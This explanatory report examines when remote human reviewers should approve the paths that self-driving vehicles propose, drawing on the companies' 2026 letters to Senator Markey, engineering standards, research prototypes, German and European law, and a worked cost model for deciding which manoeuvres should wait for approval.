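# When a remote human should approve a self-driving vehicle's proposed path

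## How a driverless vehicle asks a remote person about its path

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a driverless vehicle. Companies that run robotaxis and driverless trucks also employ people in remote centres, and the ADS can send one of them a question when it cannot determine how to proceed. It may ask about the scene, such as whether an object in the lane is an empty bag or something solid, or it may suggest a path for the person to accept, refuse or replace. Companies call these people agents, specialists, operators or tacticians, and this report calls them reviewers. A proposal is the path, manoeuvre or reading of the scene that the vehicle sends, and an approval gate is a rule that the vehicle may not act on a given proposal until a reviewer has accepted it.

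Much of the public record on this practice dates from 2026. That February, U.S. Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox). Company officers wrote the replies, which describe designs more than measured results. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that specialists give Aurora's trucks "additional human context" but does not say how often. Markey's office found in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies withheld that figure.

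### What the planner does

The planner is the part of the ADS that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Other software uses sensor data to locate lanes and nearby objects, and to predict where the moving objects will be in a few seconds. The planner uses this information to generate candidate paths, each a series of positions with times. It scores them, sends the best one to the controls, and repeats the process a fraction of a second later with newer data.

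Where engineers write the planner as rules, the score is typically a weighted sum of penalties:

cost = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × rule violations + w₃ × delay + w₄ × discomfort

The planner takes the candidate with the lowest cost. Some rules act as outright bars, whatever the other terms come to.

A learned planner gets its behaviour from data. Engineers train a neural network on recorded driving until the paths it generates resemble those that drivers took in similar scenes. A common design produces several candidates, gives each a raw score *s*, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

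pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Remote centres can supply some of the training data. Motional, a robotaxi company, describes how an agent draws a line around an obstacle, the vehicle follows it, and the company stores the line with the vehicle's sensor data. Those pairs can train a network to recommend a path for the agent to approve the next time a vehicle gets stuck in a similar place. Motional treats a completed drive as proof that the human solution worked. This slightly overstates the evidence, since one safe passage shows that the path was passable that day, not that it was the best one.

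Each share only compares a path with the other candidates, though it is easy to misread as confidence in the path. If three candidates have raw scores of 6, 3 and 2, the first gets a share of about 94%. Subtracting 5 from every raw score would leave the shares unchanged. If all three paths run through a trench that the perception software misclassified as dark asphalt, the first still gets 94%. Engineers can add other warning signs, for instance by training several networks separately and checking whether they disagree, but networks trained on the same recordings may have the same gaps.

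This matters for remote review because the ADS usually starts the exchange. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said frequent calls for help did not worry him on safety grounds. He said a vehicle that fails to call when it should and is "driving confused without realizing it" could become a safety problem. That is an expert's judgement and not a measured rate, but the reasoning is strong because an error that the ADS does not detect produces no request, so no reviewer sees it.

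### Remote assistance, remote driving and monitoring

The usual definitions come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Driverless robotaxis and trucks are Level 4. At this level, the automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions it was designed for. It must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without human help.

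SAE International defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human," of information or advice to a driverless vehicle. This help is meant to let the trip continue when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS performs the driving task throughout. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person performs part or all of that task in real time, including steering, braking, accelerating or changing gear, and has authority to overrule the ADS on the vehicle's motion.

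The line between remote assistance and driving is less clear than these definitions suggest. SAE International counts manoeuvre planning as part of the driving task, which the ADS performs entirely by itself during remote assistance. Yet its first example of remote assistance is a person giving the vehicle a new path around roadworks. In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) noticed a similar problem with object recognition. Classifying an object is part of the driving task, so on a strict reading a remote assistant could not tell the ADS what an object is. EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), a set of slides from a European symposium, avoids the problem by assigning tactical functions to remote assistance and excluding only operational ones. On that reading, a person may help choose the manoeuvre,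 including by approving a path, while the vehicle keeps second-by-second control of the steering and brakes.

Industry guidance makes the same distinction. The best practice on remote assistance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a programme within SAE's standards organisation, describes guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle" (AVSC, 2023). It uses the word "trigger" for conditions that exceed the design capabilities of the ADS and can prompt a request. The California Department of Motor Vehicles also amended its definitions of remote assistant and remote driver to align them with J3016, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

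Continuous monitoring is a different job from waiting for a vehicle's requests and reviewing them. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote monitoring as "continual oversight of vehicle operation from beyond line-of-sight", and one person may oversee several vehicles. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, since someone who hears it ring has not necessarily been monitoring it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's agents do not continuously watch a vehicle or a set of vehicles. Zoox's letter to Senator Markey describes a mixed arrangement, in which the remote team monitors the fleet but individual tacticians are not involved until the ADS sends a request. A designer should decide which of these jobs the staff have, because a person who waits for requests cannot watch for dangers that the vehicle has missed.

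### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter of 3 March 2026 contains a case that shows the whole cycle. A robotaxi is in a pickup and drop-off area, where traffic moves slowly and the traffic controls are unusual, and congestion or a temporary obstruction blocks its lane. (According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Motional's vehicles typically still operated with in-person supervision at the time.)

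Motional's *Smart Choices* gives two examples of what can trigger a request. Something may have covered a sensor, or the only open path may require crossing a lane divider, which the software forbids. A stationary car ahead does not trigger a request immediately. In a similar example at an intersection, the robotaxi connects to the remote centre once it is clear that the car in its way will not move.

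Other companies use different triggers for remote requests. Waymo's ADS may request context even when it could proceed confidently, while May Mobility's agents handle driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. The mix of triggers also shifts as the software changes. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. These are shares of the total, so they do not show whether the number of requests fell.

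Motional's robotaxi then comes to a safe stop. Most of the company's remote interactions take place while the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's vehicles need not stop to ask. Waymo says in its letter that the ADS keeps driving and making decisions while a request is open, and claims that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. Such a request seeks a second opinion, and it does little harm if nobody replies. An approval gate is stricter because the vehicle can't begin the manoeuvre until the answer arrives.

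The robotaxi sends information about the situation and a proposed plan along with its request. According to Motional, the ADS has usually generated several options by this point but lacks a clear basis for choosing among them. The agent can see through the exterior cameras and sensors but has no access to cameras or microphones in the cabin.

Next, the request must reach an available person. Waymo keeps its agents in a general pool and matches each request to someone free who is trained and certified for that type of question. Motional ranks requests, placing crashes and scenes involving emergency vehicles near the top. It also considers whether the robotaxi has a passenger, how long the vehicle has been stuck, and whether it has merely stopped in a traffic jam.

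The agent in the blocked-lane case can approve the proposed plan or suggest another. In the letter's example, the agent suggests two successive lane changes, which would take the robotaxi into an outer lane and past the obstruction instead of leaving it to wait for the traffic to clear. Motional's agents can also draw the path by hand, which takes seconds, though the vehicle may wait a minute in a particularly tricky scene. Companies differ on how much of the choice to leave to the reviewer.

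Before the robotaxi moves, the ADS checks the scene again, because a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb or a car may have pulled into the outer lane while the agent was drawing the path. If the path is clear, the ADS carries out the lane changes with its own steering and braking. If not, the vehicle stays where it is and works out a new plan with the agent. Waymo cites a similar case from a video it published in 2024, in which its vehicle delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. After the road cleared, the vehicle backed up to make space and merged.

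Some requests end without a usable answer. If the agent cannot resolve the situation remotely, Motional's vehicle remains in its minimal risk condition and the company may send field staff. If the connection drops, the ADS moves to a safe position or stays in one. Aurora has to plan for the same failure at freeway speed, and Interiano says the vehicle pulls safely off the freeway if no specialist replies.

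### Who has the last word

All seven companies claim that the ADS will disregard dangerous advice. May Mobility gives the most detail, saying that its ADS must validate any suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Nuro describes a system that overrides risky inputs from remote staff, and Zoox describes one that decides whether and how to carry out guidance. With an approval gate, the vehicle therefore moves only if the reviewer accepts the proposal and the ADS finds the path safe at the moment of execution.

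These two checks are not fully independent, because the final check relies on the same sensors and much of the same software that produced the uncertainty. It should work well for changes the ADS can detect, like the pedestrian at the kerb. It offers much less protection when the ADS asks because it cannot interpret the scene and the person then gives it a wrong interpretation. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts the companies' assurance for this reason, and cites a Waymo vehicle that passed a stopped school bus after a reviewer gave it incorrect information.

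Tesla also allows its staff to drive its vehicles in some circumstances, which J3016 calls remote driving. Its letter of 26 March 2026 describes direct control as a last resort. An operator may take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can use it to prompt a stopped vehicle to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

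### Network delay and answering time

Two delays come between the vehicle's question and its next move, and public debate often confuses them. Network delay, or latency, is the time data takes to travel between the vehicle and the centre. Answering time is how long the person needs to look, decide and respond. The vehicle may also have to wait for someone to become free. Waymo puts its median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. It says the average time from request to advice, including transmission, is "a matter of seconds".

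The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also collected figures from the other companies. A dash marks a value missing from its report.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to centre, 80 ms back | – |
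| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

The senator's staff consider this spread a serious risk and cite research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. Bogdoll and colleagues read J3016 as setting no real-time requirement for remote assistance, since the ADS keeps driving whether or not it gets an answer.

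For path approval, the reviewer's answering time matters far more than network delay. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 35 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. If the reviewer takes ten seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same pedestrian covers 14 metres and could be anywhere in the proposed path. Moving Waymo's overseas work to the United States would save roughly a fifth of a second on the round trip, which would barely reduce how far the pedestrian moves before the answer arrives. A very slow or unstable link is a more serious problem because the reviewer may be judging a frozen or broken picture. Otherwise, the vehicle has to check the scene again to guard against an out-of-date approval, and a designer can strengthen this protection by making each approval expire after a short time.

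## How much of the decision to give the reviewer

An expiry time limits how long an answer stays valid, but the designer also has to decide what the answer covers. A remote centre can leave the whole choice of path to the ADS, hand most of it to a person, or divide it somewhere in between. The table lists these options from least to most human involvement.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer does | What happens if nobody answers |
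|---|---|---|
| No gate | Nothing before the manoeuvre | The vehicle proceeds |
| Veto | Can object within a set time | The vehicle proceeds when the time runs out |
| Question about the scene | Supplies a fact, such as whether an object is solid | Depends on the design |
| One proposed path | Accepts or refuses it | The vehicle waits |
| Several proposed paths | Picks one or refuses them all | The vehicle waits |
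| Drawn path | Draws a route for the ADS to follow | The vehicle waits |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The vehicle stops |

Giving the reviewer more of the decision can make the vehicle safer or less safe. A reviewer who draws a path can use knowledge that the planner lacks, but can also make mistakes that the planner would not have made.

### Levels of automation, consent and exception

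Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published the best-known scale of this kind in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels range from level 1, where the human does all the planning, to level 10, where the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. An approval gate corresponds to level 5, where the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the human approves. At level 6 the computer announces the action and gives the human time to stop it.

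Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, described the same boundary as one between management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation may not act until the pilot agrees, while under management by exception, it may act unless the pilot objects. If a reviewer does not respond because they are busy or have lost the connection, a vehicle managed by consent stays where it is, while one managed by exception drives on.

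A single scale does not fit remote assistance very well, and the 1978 scale has no level for a machine that can veto the human. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating automation separately for gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under that scheme, a reviewer who identifies an object shares in the interpretation, and one who approves a path shares in the choice. The ADS carries out the manoeuvre in both cases. It can also reject the person's suggestion in the designs that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox describe in their letters.

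### Proceeding without an answer

Some manoeuvres should not wait for human approval. Waymo says in its letter that it alerts staff to confirm a collision, but that its ADS pulls over whether or not they do. Requiring approval would only delay the stop. Skipping approval also saves staff time and avoids holding up traffic behind a stationary vehicle.

The drawback is that nobody can catch a bad plan before the vehicle acts on it. Staff who study the recording later can prevent a repeat, but they can't protect the people who were on the road at the time. Proceeding without an answer is hardest to defend when the ADS has already detected that it cannot interpret the scene, because that is a reason to doubt its choice.

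A timed veto looks like a compromise. The vehicle announces its plan, waits a few seconds and goes ahead unless a reviewer objects. The protection depends on two quantities: the catch rate *c*, which is the share of unacceptable proposals that the reviewer would refuse given enough time, and the share *a* of reviews that finish before the window closes. If the two are independent, then:

share of unacceptable proposals stopped = c × a

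Suppose that a reviewer would refuse 80% of unacceptable proposals and finishes 70% of reviews in time. A veto would then stop 56% of unacceptable proposals, whereas a gate would stop 80%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the share of reviews finished in time will tend to fall when many vehicles call at once, so the veto gives the least protection when the centre is busiest. The veto can also fail without leaving a trace, because the log shows no objection whether the reviewer agreed or never looked.

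None of the seven companies describes a timed veto in its letter. A timed veto would suit manoeuvres where wrongly going ahead does about as little harm as waiting, such as moving from one legal stopping place to another.

### Asking about the scene

Factual questions rely on skills that people often have, such as recognising an odd object or understanding a police officer's gesture. The reviewer can answer them without knowing the vehicle's turning circle or the planner's rules. Waymo describes its agents' work as ranging from simple checks of whether a vehicle is occupied or clean to the more complex task of suggesting paths around obstacles.

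The drawback is that the reviewer may not know what the vehicle will do with the answer. A reviewer who thinks a barrier was left over from yesterday's roadworks might answer "no" to "Is the road closed?" without realizing that the vehicle may then drive past the barrier. The question's wording can also leave out the most important fact.

*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a remote operator's factual judgement leads to a new path. Smoke rises from a manhole cover, and the vehicle detects it as an obstacle blocking its only lane. After the vehicle has stood still for 25 seconds, the software calls the operator. The operator judges that the vehicle can safely ignore the smoke and moves the planner's stopping limit to a point beyond it. The planner then computes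 a trajectory straight through the smoke and returns it for approval.

In the published timeline, the operator changes the limit 26 seconds after the call and approves the trajectory four seconds later. This second check adds little time and lets the operator see the effect of the changed limit. If the trajectory is wrong, the operator adjusts the limits again and the planner generates a new trajectory. These timings come from a demonstration, so they do not establish how quickly ordinary staff would respond.

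The example also shows why the final check by the ADS offers little protection against a wrong interpretation. A vehicle that refuses every path through a detected obstacle can never drive through the smoke, so the person's answer has to override the detection. In Le Large and colleagues' design, the approval signal repeats continuously to avoid problems from connection errors. The operator watches throughout the manoeuvre and can press a button to stop it. The vehicle returns to normal driving only when the operator releases it. The design therefore takes more of the operator's time than a single click would.

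### Accepting or refusing one path

A reviewer given a single proposal sees directly what approving it would lead to and can answer quickly. The ADS has already checked that the vehicle can physically follow the path, which removes many of the errors a person might make when drawing one. May Mobility describes this arrangement most plainly in its letter, where it says its agents suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes. The company also reports controls that block expired commands, though it lists them under cybersecurity and gives no time limit.

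A reviewer who sees only the proposed path has nothing to compare it with. Squeezing past a delivery van may look reasonable until the reviewer notices that waiting 20 seconds would let the van leave. The interface should therefore offer waiting as a choice. Even a careful reviewer can only refuse a poor proposal, and refusal leaves the vehicle stuck unless there is a next step.

When a reviewer refuses a path, Motional's agents can suggest another plan, while the operator in the smoking-manhole design changes the planner's limits and receives a new trajectory. Both systems should record the reason for the refusal, since fixing a planner that proposed an unsafe path requires different changes from fixing one that missed a better path.

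### Choosing among ranked paths

Offering several paths solves part of this problem, because the reviewer can compare them. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) describes such a system, designed at the Technical University of Munich for vehicles that can continue only by leaving their operational design domain, for instance by crossing a solid line or driving over a parking area. Earlier versions of collaborative planning also generated paths for a person to choose from, but they used only the vehicle's sensors and had no destination.

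The vehicle first stops and contacts the control centre. The software adds the obstruction to a temporary copy of its detailed map and marks certain forbidden areas as drivable. It then searches the map's lane segments for the best few routes, usually three, because a longer list could overwhelm the reviewer. A second search converts each route into a path that the car can steer, including any reversing, through the free space that the sensors detect.

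The reviewer sees the paths in a three-dimensional view, with the recommended one in green. Icons show which driving limits each path would exceed. The reviewer picks a path and accepts its particular exceptions to those limits. The vehicle then checks that the answer is valid, and the exceptions lapse when the manoeuvre ends. The vehicle can stop and ask again at any point.

The ranking of routes comes from a simple cost for each map segment:

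cost = w₁ × distance + w₂ ÷ preference

Less desirable surfaces have lower preference values and therefore higher costs. In the simulations, Majstorović and Diermeyer ranked the exceptions from most to least acceptable: using a bus lane, a parking area, a pavement or off-road ground, and crossing a solid line. They give no numerical values, so suppose the values run from 5 for the bus lane down to 1 for the solid line. A detour through a parking area is 30 metres long, one over the pavement is 24 metres long, and each counts as a single segment.

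With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 120, the parking area scores 30 + 30 = 60 and the pavement scores 24 + 40 = 64, so the system recommends the parking area, which has the lower score. Halving w₂ changes the scores to 45 and 44, so the system recommends the pavement instead. The green path therefore depends on a judgement that engineers made in advance, without seeing the street. The order they used is debatable, because many drivers would rather cross a painted line on an empty road than mount a pavement.

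The published formula also has a flaw. When a segment exceeds several limits, the software adds the preference values before dividing, so breaking an extra rule lowers the penalty. In the example, the parking area alone has a penalty of 120 ÷ 4 = 30, but if the vehicle must also cross a solid line there, the penalty falls to 120 ÷ 5 = 24. Adding the separate penalties would give 30 + 120 = 150, which is closer to the evident intention.

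The labels on each path are the most useful part of the design. A reviewer who sees only a coloured line may not notice that it crosses a bus lane, whereas an icon requires the reviewer to accept the exception. The division of responsibility is less convincing. Majstorović and Diermeyer make the vehicle responsible for driving and safety, and the reviewer accountable for the legality of leaving the normal driving limits. But safety and legality overlap on a pavement, because whether a driver has a good excuse for being there depends largely on the danger to pedestrians.

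A menu also fails if the right path is missing from it, or if all three candidates share a hidden fault like the misclassified trench described earlier. The reviewer therefore needs a way to reject all three. The published tests were simulations without human participants, so the improvements in speed and stress are still predictions.

### Drawing the path

If the planner produces no useful path, the reviewer can draw one. Le Large and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In waypoint guidance, the person marks points and the vehicle's planner works out a trajectory from them. In trajectory guidance, the person specifies the whole trajectory, including its speed. Motional's hand-drawn paths seem closer to waypoint guidance, since the company leaves the execution to the ADS.

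Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, built the fuller version and tested it on a prototype taxi. The operator clicks a series of points on the display, and the software joins them with a smooth curve and assigns speeds that respect limits on acceleration and cornering. The vehicle then checks the data and tests whether the trajectory is feasible and safe. If the check fails, the operator starts again.

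When the trajectory passes, it goes back to the operator for final approval. This step exists because the traffic may have changed since the operator began drawing, and because the smooth curve can run somewhere unexpected between two clicked points. After approval, the vehicle follows the trajectory by itself while the operator watches and can trigger an emergency stop. Majstorovic and colleagues classify the method as remote driving because the operator is fully responsible for the safety of the vehicle's behaviour.

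They demonstrated it on a test track near Aachen, with passengers and a safety driver on board. The taxi repeatedly stopped at a construction site, and one experienced operator guided it about 60 metres to the far side. The operator made seven runs with a steering wheel and pedals, then seven by drawing trajectories.

| Average per run | Steering wheel and pedals | Drawn trajectory |
|---|---|---|
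| Planning time | – | 21.4 s |
| Driving time | 56.7 s | 51.2 s |
| Total | 56.7 s | 72.6 s |
| Speed | 4.09 km/h | 4.32 km/h |

Drawing took 28% longer overall, although the driving itself was about 10% quicker. These totals exclude the vehicle's handover to the remote system, which took an average of 35.7 seconds in every run. With the handover included, drawing increases the passenger's delay from about 92 to 108 seconds, or 17%. The drawn paths also stayed further from the obstacles, which made them longer. Majstorovic and colleagues attribute this to the operator having to plan ahead with a limited view of distant surroundings.

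The trial had only one operator, so it cannot show how a workforce would perform. The order of the runs also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the operator had already driven through the same site seven times before the drawing runs began. The researchers call the trial a proof of concept and say they still need to test the system with moving traffic. They also name automatic collision avoidance as the logical next addition. For a designer, the most reliable result is that drawing a short route can take around 20 seconds of undivided attention, far more than a yes or no should need.

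Drawing a path is most useful when the reviewer knows something that would take too long to convert into rules, such as a worker's instruction to pass behind a digger. It is a poor choice for routine requests, because the reviewer spends time on a route the planner could have produced.

### Driving the vehicle remotely

Remote driving is for cases where the ADS cannot follow any path. In its letter, Tesla justifies it as a way to move a vehicle out of a compromising position without waiting for a first responder or field staff. Before resorting to remote driving, operators can advise the vehicle, change its path, or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards.

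Remote driving depends on the connection. At 10 mph, Tesla's maximum for remote control, a vehicle covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, the latency that Markey's staff cited as potentially dangerous for remote driving. At 2 mph it covers about 27 centimetres. A low speed limit therefore provides much of the safety, but it also makes remote driving unsuitable for anything beyond clearing the road. Tesla also checks connection quality and vehicle health. Its letter is inconsistent about when remote control can start, giving a limit of 2 mph in one answer and requiring a stationary vehicle in another.

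Remote driving also takes the operator's full attention for as long as the vehicle moves. The operator on the Aachen track needed nearly a minute for one construction site. A centre that used remote driving for every request would need many more staff than one whose operators only approve paths.

### What the seven companies chose

The companies' letters of 2026 describe the following arrangements.

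| Company | What remote staff can do about the path | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's proposals | No |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another; direct the vehicle to move or stop in unusual scenes | No |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or nudge the vehicle | Up to 10 mph |
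| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |

May Mobility and Motional make approval central to the reviewer's job. Aurora, Waymo and Zoox prefer to speak of advice or guidance, and Interiano compares Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who support human truck drivers. Zoox's tacticians can see the actions the ADS intends to take, so they may also be judging a proposed path, though Zoox does not call their answer an approval.

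Calling the agent's reply "advice" or a "gate" doesn't establish whether the vehicle has to wait for it. A Waymo vehicle that resolves its own question before the agent replies didn't need approval to proceed. But if the same vehicle is stopped behind a fallen tree and can't proceed until someone suggests a path, the advice acts as a gate. To compare two systems, an auditor should test what each vehicle does when the answer is late, negative or absent.

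The companies also wrote under political pressure, since Markey's question about whether remote staff drive the vehicles gave each company a reason to describe the staff's role as small. Waymo has had at least one outside audit, in 2025, when the certification company TÜV SÜD examined its remote assistance programme, including whether the work met the definition of assistance rather than driving. Waymo reports that the audit confirmed that the programme follows the AVSC best practice. That result supports Waymo's use of the term "assistance" but does not measure the quality of its agents' answers.

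### Checking the whole route beforehand

At one extreme, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reviewed the entire route when a generative AI model planned drives for the Perseverance Mars rover in December 2025. They also ran the commands through a software replica of the rover before sending them. Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could have corrected a mistake as it happened.

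This works because rocks and sand barely change while engineers examine them, and a rover can wait for hours without blocking anyone. On a city street, the traffic would change long before an hour-long review of a lane change was finished, and the waiting car would block other people. The Mars drives are therefore weak evidence for reviewing every robotaxi manoeuvre in advance.

A company can still examine the fixed part of a road journey in that way. It could inspect a planned diversion around month-long roadworks, test it in simulation and approve it once for the whole fleet. The ADS would then deal with the cars and pedestrians it meets there, and remote reviewers would see only departures from the approved route.

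### What the law requires

The law limits this choice in some countries. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver. Since 2022, an amendment has let an automated driving system satisfy that requirement if the vehicle complies with national technical and operating rules. The amendment lets each country decide what a remote reviewer must approve.

Germany comes closest to making an approval gate compulsory. *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a set of slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, lists "No driver" and "No remote driving" among the starting points of Germany's 2021 reform. The reform instead created the technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres. The official text of the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*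 (1909), includes amendments up to May 2026.

Section 1e requires the vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law, a duty that the Library of Congress (2021) also lists in its English summary. The vehicle must then propose possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough data to decide whether to approve one. If a broken-down lorry blocks a lane beside a solid line, for example, a German vehicle must stop, propose crossing the line and wait for approval, even if its planner rates the gap as safe.

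Section 1f then obliges the supervisor to assess the proposal and release the vehicle for it once three conditions hold:

- the vehicle has signalled the proposed manoeuvre
- its data allow the supervisor to judge the situation
- the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety

This is stricter than simply allowing the supervisor to approve. Under the section's wording, a supervisor who has adequate data and sees no danger should release the vehicle, but poor data are reason enough to withhold release. If the designer sends too little information, the supervisor therefore cannot lawfully approve.

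The act also allows the reverse arrangement, in which the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre for the vehicle to carry out itself if some other impairment stops it from managing the driving task. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger people. It must also alert the supervisor early enough for them to respond, and enter a minimal risk condition if the radio link fails. The law does not require the supervisor to watch the journey continuously.

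Section 1g requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of released manoeuvres, along with commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside. It does not list refusals as their own item, so a company that wants to know how often its supervisors reject the vehicle's proposals should record refusals separately.

The current act also accepts vehicles with a European type-approval, but lists this alongside the technical requirements of section 1e, not as a substitute for them. European approval alone would therefore not remove the duty to propose manoeuvres for release. Germany drafted separate rules for remote driving in 2024.

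France permits approvals but does not make them central to its system. A 2021 decree lets an authorised remote operator give instructions or "acknowledge maneuvers proposed by the system", according to the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024). In the ministry's non-binding interpretation, the system remains responsible for carrying out a manoeuvre it proposed and the operator acknowledged. The operator must hold a driving licence for the vehicle's category.

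The same document summarises the European Union's type-approval regulation of 2022, which bars the remote intervention operator from driving a fully automated vehicle. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle may leave its safe stop only once the system's own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. The EU therefore does not require a human to approve the restart, whereas Germany requires human approval for manoeuvres that break traffic law. The vehicle must record its requests to the remote operator and the operator's input.

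Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of vehicles that travel without a responsible user on board and leaves much of the detail to regulations. California controls who does the work, according to the companies' letters. Nuro reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits, and Zoox cites a state rule on training. Neither company mentions a California requirement to get human approval for particular manoeuvres.

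## Which proposals should wait for approval

Where the law leaves the choice open, a designer can compare the expected loss from asking a reviewer with the expected loss from not asking. The result depends on whether the vehicle would drive on or stay put without a reviewer, and the rules for these two cases are nearly opposite.

### If the vehicle would otherwise go ahead

Let *p* be the chance that the proposed path is unacceptable and *L* the average loss if the vehicle drives an unacceptable path. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. A reviewer with catch rate *r* (written *c* in the veto formula above) reduces the expected loss by p·r·L.

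Every request costs an amount *D* for the reviewer's time and the vehicle's wait. The reviewer will also refuse a share *f* of the acceptable paths by mistake, and each of those refusals costs *R*, mostly in further delay. Review pays when:

p·r·L > D + (1 − p)·f·R

The two sides are equal at *p* = (D + f·R) / (r·L + f·R). For illustration only, take L = $50,000, r = 0.8, f = 0.02, R = $5 and D = $1. The break-even *p* is then 1.10 / 40,000.10, or about 1 in 36,000. If the reviewer catches only 40% of unacceptable paths, it rises to about 1 in 18,000. Catch rates tend to fall when bad proposals are rare, so a designer shouldn't assume that reviewers will match the rate they achieved in training.

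Mistaken refusals hardly matter in this example, since they add ten cents to a cost of one dollar, but the size of the loss matters a great deal. If the worst a bad path can do is block a junction, at a cost of $500, the vehicle should ask only when *p* exceeds about 1 in 360. The cost of asking also matters, and it rises when the remote centre is busy. At D = $10, with the example's original loss, the break-even is about 1 in 4,000.

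For this rule, *p* should count only the bad paths that the ADS would still follow after its last check. If the ADS would abandon a path anyway, for example because a cyclist has moved into it, the reviewer has nothing to prevent.

### If the vehicle would otherwise stay stopped

A stopped vehicle that can't move without permission poses no risk of driving a bad path until somebody says yes. Let *S* be the cost of leaving it where it is, including the passenger's delay, the blocked lane, a visit by field staff and the chance that another car runs into it. Asking saves *S* each time the reviewer approves an acceptable path. It also exposes people to the unacceptable paths that the reviewer approves by mistake. Asking pays when:

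(1 − p)·(1 − f)·S > D + p·(1 − r)·L

With S = $100 and the other numbers unchanged, the break-even value of *p* is about 1 in 100, and this time the vehicle should ask only if *p* is below that. If the catch rate falls to 0.4, the break-even value drops to about 1 in 310.

The table follows 1,000 proposals, 10 of them unacceptable, past a reviewer who catches 80% of the bad ones.

| | Vehicle would go ahead | Vehicle would stay stopped |
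|---|---|---|
| Bad paths driven without a reviewer | 10 | 0 |
| Bad paths driven with a reviewer | 2 | 2 |
| Change | 8 fewer | 2 more |

The same reviewer, working equally well, lowers the risk in one column and raises it in the other. The extra risk may be worth taking, because a robotaxi that stays stopped is useless and may be blocking an ambulance. But a company that reports only how many bad proposals its reviewers refused would report eight in both columns.

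Motional describes vehicles that stop before they call, so the second rule applies to most of their requests. The German procedure for manoeuvres that break traffic law also starts from a stopped vehicle. In these cases the designer should look for ways to reduce the harm from a mistaken approval, such as a low speed limit during the manoeuvre. Motional's software also refuses suggestions that break driving rules, such as mounting a kerb or cutting across a parking lot, which blocks some of the worst answers a tired agent could give.

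### Fixed rules as triggers

Both rules need a value for *p*, and the simplest substitute is a list of situations in which the vehicle must always ask. *System and Method for Remotely Assisting Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Rust, Vogt and colleagues, 2017), a patent application by the robotaxi company Cruise, gives an early list that includes impaired sensors, an unrecognised object in the road, a pedestrian behaving erratically, and a blocked lane where the only way past crosses a double yellow line. The application doesn't show what Cruise's cars did, but it describes an inexpensive step that later designs could use, in which the car requests a view from the cameras of another driverless car nearby before calling a person.

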